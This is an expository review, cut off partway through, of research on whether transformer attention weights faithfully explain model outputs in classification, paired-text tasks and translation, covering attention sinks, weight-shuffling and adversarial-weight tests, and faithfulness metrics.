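# How well attention weights explain transformer outputs in different tasks

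## What attention weights are and how their explanatory value is tested

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, computes while it processes text. The network reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Whenever it updates its representation of one token, it assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each token it can draw on and combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The weights add up to 1 and require no extra computation to obtain, so people often read them as a record of which parts of the input mattered for the output.

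Whether attention weights explain a model's output has been in dispute since 2019, when researchers found they could scramble the weights in many text classifiers without changing the answers much. Studies of translation, speech recognition and question answering from supplied documents have found more support for attention as an explanation. Perhaps only some tasks make a model depend on its attention. But the studies also differ in the networks they examine, which part of the attention they read, and what they count as a good explanation.

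### How one attention head works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which is built from layers that each contain several attention heads working in parallel. A layer receives one vector (a list of numbers) for every token position. Each head multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value.

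To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position $j$. The result is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The head divides these scores by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, because dot products of long vectors would otherwise grow too large. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, which makes the results positive and forces them to sum to 1. These are the attention weights. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

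$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

Each term of that sum multiplies the weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ by the value vector $v_j$, which a plot of the weights doesn't show. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens (a start-of-text marker, "not" and "good") whose scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Length of value vector | Length after weighting |
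|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| not | 0.245 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.49 |
| good | 0.090 | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.45 |

The output is roughly (0.43, 0.76). The start marker gets two thirds of the attention but contributes least to the output, while "good" gets less than a tenth of the attention and contributes nearly as much as "not".

If one deletes the start marker altogether, however, the softmax redistributes its weight to the other two tokens, which now get 0.731 and 0.269, and the output grows to about (1.08, 2.27), nearly three times as long. The marker therefore adds almost no content of its own, but its presence reduces the contributions of the other tokens. Whether it appears to matter depends on whether one blanks its value or removes the token.

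Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. They applied this to BERT, an early transformer that encodes text rather than generating it, using 992 Wikipedia passages. For the separator token that BERT places between texts, the weight and the length of the vector it multiplies had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Short vectors therefore systematically offset large weights mostly for special tokens and punctuation, but vector lengths also vary for ordinary words, and the weights do not reflect that variation.

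A head's output also goes through further processing before the model produces its own output. The layer combines the outputs of all its heads, transforms them again and adds the result to the vector already at that position. A separate feed-forward network then processes the sum. The original transformer has 144 heads across its encoder and decoder, each with its own attention weights, so describing the attention weights of the whole model requires choosing some heads or averaging over them.

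### Attention sinks

The start marker in the example is a small attention sink, an uninformative token, often the first or last, that collects large attention weights. The name comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which found that models processing long text through a moving window work properly again once they can also attend to the first four tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, stresses that the mismatch between a token's high weight and its small contribution makes it a sink, not the high weight alone.

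Sinks receive much of the attention in current models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the start marker. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. The figure was still 91% when the input was random tokens, so the pattern is very unlikely to be a response to meaning.

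The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to a head, and weight placed on a token with a tiny value vector has little effect on the head's output. Barbero and colleagues show this in one head of Gemma 7B, which concentrates its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and otherwise on the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest. Consistent with this, no sinks formed when Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with an attention function whose weights need not sum to 1. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, suppressed sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, which suggests that sinks result from design and training choices rather than from anything language requires.

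Sinks may be more than noise, though. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start marker from Gemma's input, a one-word change elsewhere disturbed the other tokens' representations much more, as expected from the arithmetic above. According to recent work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink also carries global information that shapes the output in models that process images and text.

### Self-attention, cross-attention and what tasks require

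In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from the output being generated, and the keys and values come from a separately encoded input, such as a German sentence that the model is translating into English. The original transformer uses self-attention within the encoder and within the decoder, and cross-attention between them. Most large language models today are decoder-only and use only self-attention. When such a model answers a question about documents, the documents, the question and the partly written answer form one sequence, so "attention to the source" means the part of self-attention directed at the documents.

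After the first layer, the vector at the position of "good" already contains information from its neighbours, so neither kind of attention weight corresponds directly to the raw input. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, raise this problem, called context mixing, for speech, where cross-attention gives weights to encoder positions that may each contain information from elsewhere in the recording.

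Attention has to do different things in different tasks. In single-label classification, where a model assigns one label to a whole text, attention has to pool many tokens into one summary. In a simple classifier with one attention layer, each weight depends on the token's own vector and on a learned vector that stays the same for every text. If the evidence is spread across the text, as it often is, many different sets of weights will produce a summary that leads to the same label. In a paired-text task, such as answering a question about a paragraph, the weights over the paragraph have to change with the question, and equal weights may give too little emphasis to the one sentence that contains the answer. In generation, the weights have to change at each step, because the source word needed for the third word of a translation is rarely the one needed for the tenth. Some output words depend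 little on the source, though. For example, an English speaker can supply "gentlemen" after "ladies and" without seeing the text being translated.

### Influence, faithfulness and plausibility

To say whether weights explain an output, one needs a notion of what mattered that does not itself rely on attention. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use removal: tokens influence a model if taking them out would substantially change what it generates. For a part $s$ of the input $X$ and a generated text $Y$, their measure comes down to

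$$\text{influence}(s) = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without } s)$$

Ablation means removing or masking something and measuring the change in the output. If deleting a sentence cuts the probability of an answer from 0.8 to 0.2, the sentence's influence is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, about 1.4.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two and imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached any answer. They conclude that human judgements and human-made reference answers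 cannot measure faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary by model and task.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition. The scores must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind used in the model's training. Much of the literature relies on tests that don't meet the second condition, because they shuffle attention weights and ordinary training never does.

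### The tests

Researchers have gone about this in five main ways.

- They change the weights, for example by shuffling them or making them equal, and keep the input as it is. If the output stays the same, the original weights were not necessary for it. If the output changes, the model was using its weights, but the most heavily weighted tokens need not be the most influential ones.
- They compare weights in translation models with word alignments, which are records of which source word corresponds to which word of the translation. A good match shows that attention recovers correspondences people recognise, so this is closer to a test of plausibility. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, point out that alignments ignore words the model predicts from its own earlier output. "Gentlemen" was such a word in their example,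 and a weight that misses its German counterpart may be the more faithful one.
- They compare weights with a saliency map, a set of scores for all input parts computed from gradients or from the effects of altering the input. Agreement would mean that attention can stand in for a much more expensive measurement, provided the map is itself right. That is a real proviso: Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, cite a comparison in which established explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another.
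- They disable heads, among them the retrieval heads that copy from a long context, and see which abilities suffer. This can establish that the model needs a head for a task, not that the head's weights explain a particular answer.
- They ablate source passages and check whether the passages with the most attention were the ones whose removal hurt the answer most. This comes nearest to the definition of influence. It can still mislead when two passages contain the same fact, because removing either one alone changes little.

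### The task-dependence claim and its rivals

The claim is that, for the same kind of model and the same way of reading its attention, weights track influence more closely when the output depends on a second text, or on the text generated so far, than when the model gives one label to one text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) make the best-known version of this claim in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. They argue that in a simple classifier, where only the token's own vector varies, the attention layer acts as a gate that turns tokens up or down, and that its weights therefore do not reflect the reasons for a prediction. This conclusion does not follow, because a gate that shuts out a token could still be quite informative about which tokens counted, so the claim has to rest on experiments.

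Architecture, rather than the task, may explain the weak results for classification. The main experiments by Vashishth and colleagues used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order, with an attention layer on top. When they shuffled the weights inside transformers, performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including classification. This suggests that the weak results come from a certain kind of pooling layer more than from classification itself. Architecture also affects the translation results, because cross-attention is the only route from the source to the output in an encoder-decoder model, so scrambling it is bound to reduce performance.

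The choice of heads could matter as much as the task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show three heads of the model Phi-3.5-mini as it answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One gives high weights to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the source text, while the other two give high weights to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads blends these patterns together. They also note that earlier attention-based methods for tracing answers to a supplied context were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. Since the task was the same, differences between tasks can't fully explain why accuracy varies.

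In text generation, more attention to a token does not guarantee that it has more effect on the output either. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention that generative models pay to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. This had no effect on GPT-2 or a one-billion-parameter LLaMA, and had mixed or slightly harmful results in two other models. But they confirmed the increase only at short distances and measured behaviour at longer ones. Function words are also a poor proxy for a passage that contains an answer.

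Finally, an apparent difference between tasks may come from the tests used. If one group shuffles weights in classifiers and another scores translation models against alignments, a gap between their results may reflect the tests more than the tasks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the general point that tests of faithfulness are proxies with different assumptions, so their verdicts can vary across tasks and models. The direction of a task effect was also not obvious in advance. In Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example of a method whose faithfulness varied by task, the method succeeded on film reviews and failed on question answering. A clean comparison would change the task and hold the model, the heads and the test fixed. Such comparisons are scarce, since Bibal and colleagues found that contributions to the debate often rest on one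 or two tasks chosen by the researchers, with different architectures around the attention layer.

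## Changing the weights in text classifiers

The dispute began with networks much simpler than today's language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained classifiers in which an encoder turns each word into a vector, an attention layer computes a weighted sum of the vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a label. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and keeps a memory of the words it has processed. The attention layer had a single set of weights, so there were no multiple heads to choose among.

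Jain and Wallace tested models on seven datasets in which each text had one of two labels. The texts included IMDb film reviews, single sentences about films from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), AG News stories, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, and hospital discharge summaries, which the model sorted by diabetes diagnosis or type of anemia. They also tested models on question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

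### Shuffled weights, same label

If attention weights explain predictions, Jain and Wallace reasoned, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

They ranked the words of each text in three ways: by attention, by gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed), and by leave-one-out score (how much deleting the word changes the output). They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the classification datasets, attention's average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and with leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated with each other more strongly than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

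When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose considerably, to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same classification datasets. With the LSTM, paired-text tasks did no better than classification on this test, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.30 for question answering and 0.36 to 0.42 for inference. Jain and Wallace concede that long paragraphs full of irrelevant words may lower such correlations, but the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

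They then shuffled the attention weights in the trained models 100 times for each text, without changing the word vectors, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on the word "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, including some where one word had most of the weight.

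In a more aggressive test, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that favoured "was" over "waste" and left the prediction at 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to the maximum.

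The clearest exception was the discharge summaries of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Shuffling the attention weights changed those predictions a lot, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words indicate the diagnosis, so the model can't reach the right label without attending to them. Because this task is also single-label classification, the result suggests that the distribution of evidence in a text matters more than the number of labels.

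### Removing the most heavily weighted parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only the weaker claim that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. In trained classifiers, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. The classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews into five or ten ratings.

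Serrano and Smith mainly tested hierarchical models, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. They manipulated only the sentence layer. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, and when it did not, the two weights tended to be close. So the ranking of the weights was somewhat informative about which sentences mattered. But in 84–90% of test texts, neither removal changed the label, even though the layer typically covered ten sentences or fewer.

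They next removed items one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label with few removals. Ranking by attention beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often did much better. In ten of their 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking changed the label with fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In each of the 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

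The comparison somewhat favours gradients. The gradient here has a sign and is calculated for the label the model chose, so ranking by gradient can put items that support that label first. Attention weights have no sign, so ranking by attention may put items that count against the label first.

Serrano and Smith also varied the encoder. When attention covered all the words of a text, models with convolutional encoders, which let each word's vector draw only on nearby words, needed fewer removals to change the label than models with recurrent ones. With no encoder, the number fell sharply, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Some of that fall probably reflects more fragile models, since random removals also changed the label sooner. Fragility is less likely to explain why attention improved relative to gradients, which happened with the task unchanged.

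### What counts as a fair alternative

The best-known reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), accepts Jain and Wallace's correlations but disputes their adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text and independently of the part of the network that computes them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them all to one number, so it is unsurprising that other weights can produce the same number. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may offer *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one, although they grant that this defence is weaker if an explanation must identify what was responsible for the output.

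By their standard, a fair alternative has to come from one model that produces different weights consistently across a whole dataset. They trained such adversaries to imitate a base model's predictions while moving away from its attention. For each text, the adversary $a$ minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the base model. TVD, or total variation distance, measures how far apart the predictions are (with two labels, it is the difference in the probability of either one). KL divergence measures how far apart the attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary gains from disagreeing about attention.

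They also tested whether the models needed attention at all by training versions whose weights were always equal. Finally, they took the weights from each LSTM and used them as fixed weights in a simpler network, a perceptron that processes each word without its context. If the weights reflect something real about the words, the perceptron should perform better with them.

The table reports F1 scores, which measure accuracy by balancing false alarms against misses and have a maximum of 1. All the adversaries use $\lambda = 0.001$.

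| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | LSTM, adversary | Perceptron, equal weights | Perceptron, LSTM's weights | Perceptron, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

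Replacing learned attention with equal weights lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on SST, AG News and the hockey-or-baseball dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter then dropped the last two as useless for the debate. If a classifier does as well without learned attention, scrambling its attention gives little evidence about whether attention explains models that need it.

The trained adversaries partly supported Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, the adversary matched the base model's F1 score while its attention weights diverged from the base model's by an average of 0.615, near the maximum. On Diabetes, an adversary that diverged as much lost accuracy, but one with a divergence of 0.409 kept the F1 score at 0.775. Overall, changing the weights made the adversaries' predictions differ more from the base model's than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. Eight retrainings from different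 random starts showed that the weights for non-diabetic patients vary a great deal anyway, which makes large adversarial differences there less impressive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter rely most on the perceptron test. The adversaries' weights hurt the perceptron's performance badly on SST and IMDb, where equal weights would have worked better, while the original LSTM's weights helped on every dataset. They conclude that attention learns something meaningful about the words during ordinary training. That seems right, but it doesn't establish that the weights are faithful to the LSTM. The LSTM's vector at "was" may contain information from the entire review, so attending to "was" could work well for the LSTM and be useless to a perceptron that sees only the word. The perceptron test shows that attention tends to be highest on words that are informative by themselves.

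The adversarial method also failed to produce different attention weights when *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend it from classification to question answering and inference. This is only weak evidence that paired-text tasks constrain attention more, because an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no alternatives exist, and Jain and Wallace's correlations for these tasks were no better.

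### Why a single label loosens the link

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, offer a mechanism that makes sense of most of these results. The final layer of such a classifier multiplies the weighted sum of vectors by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$. Since the attention weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1, one can rewrite the result as

$$W\sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_i \alpha_i (W h_i + b)$$

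Each term in brackets is the score the model would give if all its attention were on position $i$. If these scores are nearly the same at every position, their weighted average will be nearly the same for any weights.

Suppose three positions have scores of 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0 and attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Swapping the first and last weights raises the probability of the label from 0.95 to 0.96. If the scores were 0.1, 0 and 6, the same swap would lower it from 0.99 to 0.66.

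Tutek and Šnajder found that ordinary LSTM classifiers resemble the first case. In an example from SST, most words, including those with no sentiment of their own, gave nearly the same probability as the final prediction. When a single position had all the attention, the probability of the correct label averaged 0.89 on AG News and 0.57 on the anemia summaries, compared with 0.5 for a neutral position. Shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 3.9 points (out of 100) on AG News and 22.4 on anemia, as expected from the algebra.

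Recurrent encoders can produce this uniformity because every position has access to the whole text. The training objective doesn't discourage it either, since it rewards the correct label but not keeping the vector at "waste" recognisably about that word. An LSTM can therefore overwrite a word it no longer needs with the classification it has already reached. This explanation doesn't require the argument that attention in a classifier is merely a gate.

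Redundancy in a text makes it easier to change the attention weights without changing the label. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sports in which any one of several sentences is enough to identify the topic, so attention can move from one to another. Redundancy also affects the measurements researchers use to judge attention. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) warns that removing a few tokens from a highly redundant text may barely change the prediction. Attention's poor agreement with leave-one-out scores could therefore be partly due to a weakness in the scores.

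### Restoring the link through training

If a missing training goal is the cause, adding one should help. Tutek and Šnajder tried several changes to the LSTM. One, tying, penalises the distance between a word's input vector and the encoder's vector at the same position. Another also trains the model to predict masked words. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost when the researchers shuffled its attention weights after training.

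| Dataset | Ordinary training | Tying | Masked-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Hockey or baseball | 14.1 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDb | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anemia | 22.4 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

These figures are for additive attention, which computes the weights with a small neural network. Tying also increased the loss on all five datasets with dot-product attention, the kind that transformers use, and it never lowered F1 by more than 1.7 points before shuffling. Masked-word prediction was less reliable and made no improvement on SST or IMDb with dot-product attention. Attaching the original word vector to the encoder's output had little effect on most datasets, presumably because the model could still use the encoder's output.

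Even the ordinary models depended somewhat on their weights. Forcing equal weights onto a finished IMDb classifier lowered its score by 10 points, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's version, trained with equal weights throughout, lost only about 2. A model may be able to learn the task without attention but still rely on attention if it was trained with it.

A larger loss after shuffling shows only that the model uses its attention weights. The scores at individual positions are more informative. Tying lowered the average probability on AG News from 0.89 to 0.62, so fewer positions could determine the classification on their own.

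*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) introduces a method called task-scaling. The model learns a score $s$ for every word in its vocabulary, independent of context, and the weighted sum becomes $\sum_i h_i \alpha_i s_{x_i}$, where $x_i$ is the word at position $i$. A word like "horrible" can get a large score wherever it appears. The paper tests the method with five encoders and five classification datasets, deleting words from the input in order of importance until the predicted label changes.

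The gains from task-scaling depended heavily on how words were ranked. When words were ranked by attention weight times gradient, the simplest kind of task-scaling reduced the share of words that had to be deleted to change the label. That share fell from 44% to 20% with an LSTM encoder and from 52% to 29% with BERT. When words were ranked by raw weight alone, it fell only from 56% to 48% with the LSTM and rose slightly with two simpler encoders. Deleting just the top word by raw weight changed the label less often after task-scaling than before for four of the five encoders.

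The formula suggests that this happens because task-scaling moves part of each word's importance from $\alpha_i$ to $s_{x_i}$. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes that factor, but the raw weight doesn't. Task-scaling therefore made a combination of attention and gradients much more faithful without fixing the raw weights that people usually plot. Still, both studies changed how closely attention tracks the words without changing the texts or labels, so single-label classification can't by itself determine how weak the link is.

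### Evidence for and against a label

An attention weight between 0 and 1 cannot show that a phrase counts against the predicted label. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classifies the review as negative, but raw attention gives both phrases positive scores, so a reader of the heatmap could easily take "good service" for a reason behind the negative label.

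The test removes the input with the highest score and checks whether the model's confidence in its label goes down. If confidence goes up, the input that supposedly explained the label was working against it, and this counts as a violation. Across the LSTM, convolutional and other non-transformer models tested, raw attention produced violations 31% of the time, random scores 43%, and attention multiplied by its gradient 7%. Those averages include paired-text tasks and questions about images, but the results for two classification datasets were similar. Raw attention produced violations 31% of the time on Yelp and 28% on AG News, compared with 2% and 3% when multiplied by its gradient.

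Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the missing sign, but their own breakdown shows that the size of the gradient also matters. Multiplying attention by only the sign of the gradient reduced violations to 16% on Yelp and 18% on AG News. Multiplying by only its size, which leaves every score positive, reduced them to 15% and 7%. Raw attention therefore also gives high weight to the wrong inputs. Many of them have too little influence for their direction to be reliable, so adding a sign to the same list of words would fix only part of the problem.

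Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a word counts for or against the predicted label. This probably matters more in sentiment classification than in tasks where the model copies an answer, because reviews often contain both positive and negative evidence. It also means that tests based on the absolute size of an effect, such as Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out scores, can rate attention highly for identifying an influential word even when a reader would misunderstand the word's role.

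### Transformer classifiers since 2025

Almost all of the classification results above come from one attention layer on top of an encoder. Even in their BERT experiments, Chrysostomou and Aletras added such a layer and did not examine BERT's internal heads. The layer's raw weights did worse with BERT than with the other four encoders, and on average 59% of the words had to be deleted before the label changed. Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary tests with deeper LSTMs showed a similar pattern. On IMDb, shuffling the weights lowered performance by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. The weights of a pooling layer evidently become less informative as the layers below it mix the words' representations more.

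That doesn't settle what happens inside a transformer, where attention itself does much of the mixing of information between tokens. Vashishth and colleagues showed that shuffling a transformer's internal attention weights damages classification. Recent work mostly treats these weights as one part of an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attention rollout and relevance propagation as standard methods for transformers. Rollout multiplies the weights through successive layers, while relevance propagation traces the class score backwards through both the attention and the feed-forward parts. Rollout may not improve much on raw attention. In Liu and colleagues' tests of transformers that answer questions about images, rollout produced violations 43% of the time, compared with 45% for raw attention and 21% for a method that combines attention with gradients across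 all layers.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, also combine attention weights with gradients from every layer and head. They then divide the credit among tokens using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. In the simplest version, the payoff of a group of tokens is the sum of their separate terms, so each token's Shapley value is its own term and the method reduces to attention times gradient. Their results show that attention can contribute to a useful explanation. However, they set negative gradients to zero, which discards evidence against the label, so Liu and colleagues' objection about opposing evidence still applies.

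*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, October 2026) applies attention times gradient and four other explanation methods, but not raw attention, to a transformer that sorts medical abstracts into five categories. It measures how much the methods' top 20 tokens overlap. The methods agreed well on clearly defined categories and much less where the model was uncertain. Agreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is faithful, but this difference suggests that an explanation method can look better or worse depending on how easy the texts are. The model chooses a label by judging whether the abstract implies a sentence describing each category, which turns single-label classification into a paired-text task with the same labels.

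The most direct recent comparison involving raw weights comes from language models that generate text. *Contribution Weights* (2026) scores each token by combining its attention weight with the size and direction of the value vector it multiplies. When the value vectors of low-scoring tokens were removed, the combined scores predicted the damage better than raw weights did, for every model, dataset and removal rate tested. This extends the evidence against raw weights from recurrent classifiers to text generation.

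## The same changes made in classification, paired-text tasks and translation

To test whether the weak results for classifiers carry over to other tasks, Vashishth and colleagues made the same changes to the weights in classification of reviews and news, paired-text tasks (inference and question answering), and translation between English and German. Their recurrent models were similar to Jain and Wallace's, so the architecture stays roughly the same while the task changes.

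### How a second text enters the weights

In the classifier, the attention layer computes a score for each position $i$ from the encoder's vector $h_i$, which then goes through the usual softmax:

$$s_i = c^\top \tanh(W h_i + b)$$

Training sets $W$, $b$ and $c$, which then stay the same for every text. Vashishth and colleagues point out that this resembles a gated layer, which has the form

$$f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

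Here $X$ holds the vectors for all positions, $g$ computes a gate setting for each vector, $\sigma$ maps the settings to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each vector by its setting. If $f$ leaves the vectors unchanged, $g$ is the score above, and a softmax replaces $\sigma$, the result is the weighted vectors that an attention layer then adds up.

The match is slightly inexact, because an ordinary gate sets each position independently, while in a softmax raising one position's weight lowers the others. But the ratio of two weights, $\alpha_i/\alpha_j = \exp(s_i - s_j)$, still depends only on their two vectors, and the layer applies the same scoring rule to every text.

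In the paired-text model, the score also depends on $q$, the encoder's final vector for the second text:

$$s_i = c^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q)$$

The same premise can now get different weights for different hypotheses. This requires the tanh. Without it, the score would be the sum of $c^\top W_1 h_i$ and $c^\top W_2 q$. The second term would be equal at every position, so the softmax would cancel it and the second text would have no effect on the weights.

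In translation, the current state of the decoder (the part that writes the output) serves as $q$, so the weights can change with every output word. Suppose two source words have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the score is a dot product. A decoder state of (1, 0) gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and a state of (0, 1) swaps those weights.

Vashishth and colleagues infer that attention can show why a model produced its output in these tasks, where attention does not reduce to a gate. But the paired-text weights could equally be called a gate whose settings depend on two texts, and the derivation doesn't show which kind of gate better identifies the tokens that led to an output. It does suggest that removing the learned weights should hurt performance more in a paired-text model than in a single-text one, since the paired-text weights carry information about the second text.

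### Equal, random and shuffled weights

Vashishth and colleagues changed the attention weights either throughout training and testing or only at test time. Using equal weights throughout shows whether a model can learn the task without selective attention, while changing the weights only at test time shows whether a trained model relies on the ones it learned.

The table gives results for the models with additive attention. The scores are BLEU for the two translation datasets, Multi30k and News Commentary, and accuracy in percent for the others. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. SNLI and MultiNLI are inference datasets. CNN has questions about news articles, and this bAbI task has questions you can answer from one sentence of a simple story.

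| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal throughout | Equal at test only | Shuffled at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
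| Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Random weights lowered performance about as much as equal weights did. Across the four classification datasets and two model designs, training with equal weights lowered scores by about half a point on average. Vashishth and colleagues report an average relative loss of 0.1% for classification, 49.5% for paired-text tasks and 51.2% for translation. Their tables support the last two figures, but the classification losses average about 0.6%, which is still far smaller than the losses on the other tasks.

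Some trained models, like Tutek and Šnajder's IMDb classifier, relied on their attention weights much more than the half-point loss suggests. Shuffling the weights in a hierarchical model lowered its score on Yelp by 10.7 points. Translation models also adapt when they are trained with equal weights. On Multi30k, a model trained this way still reached 20.9 BLEU, while one given equal weights only at test time scored 1.9.

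### Why the inference models fell to chance

With equal attention weights throughout, accuracy on SNLI fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. A model that had only lost the ability to pick out important words should have done better.

How the dataset was built helps explain the collapse. For SNLI, introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true hypothesis and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one. Since each premise appears with all three labels, the premise alone gives almost no clue to the right one.

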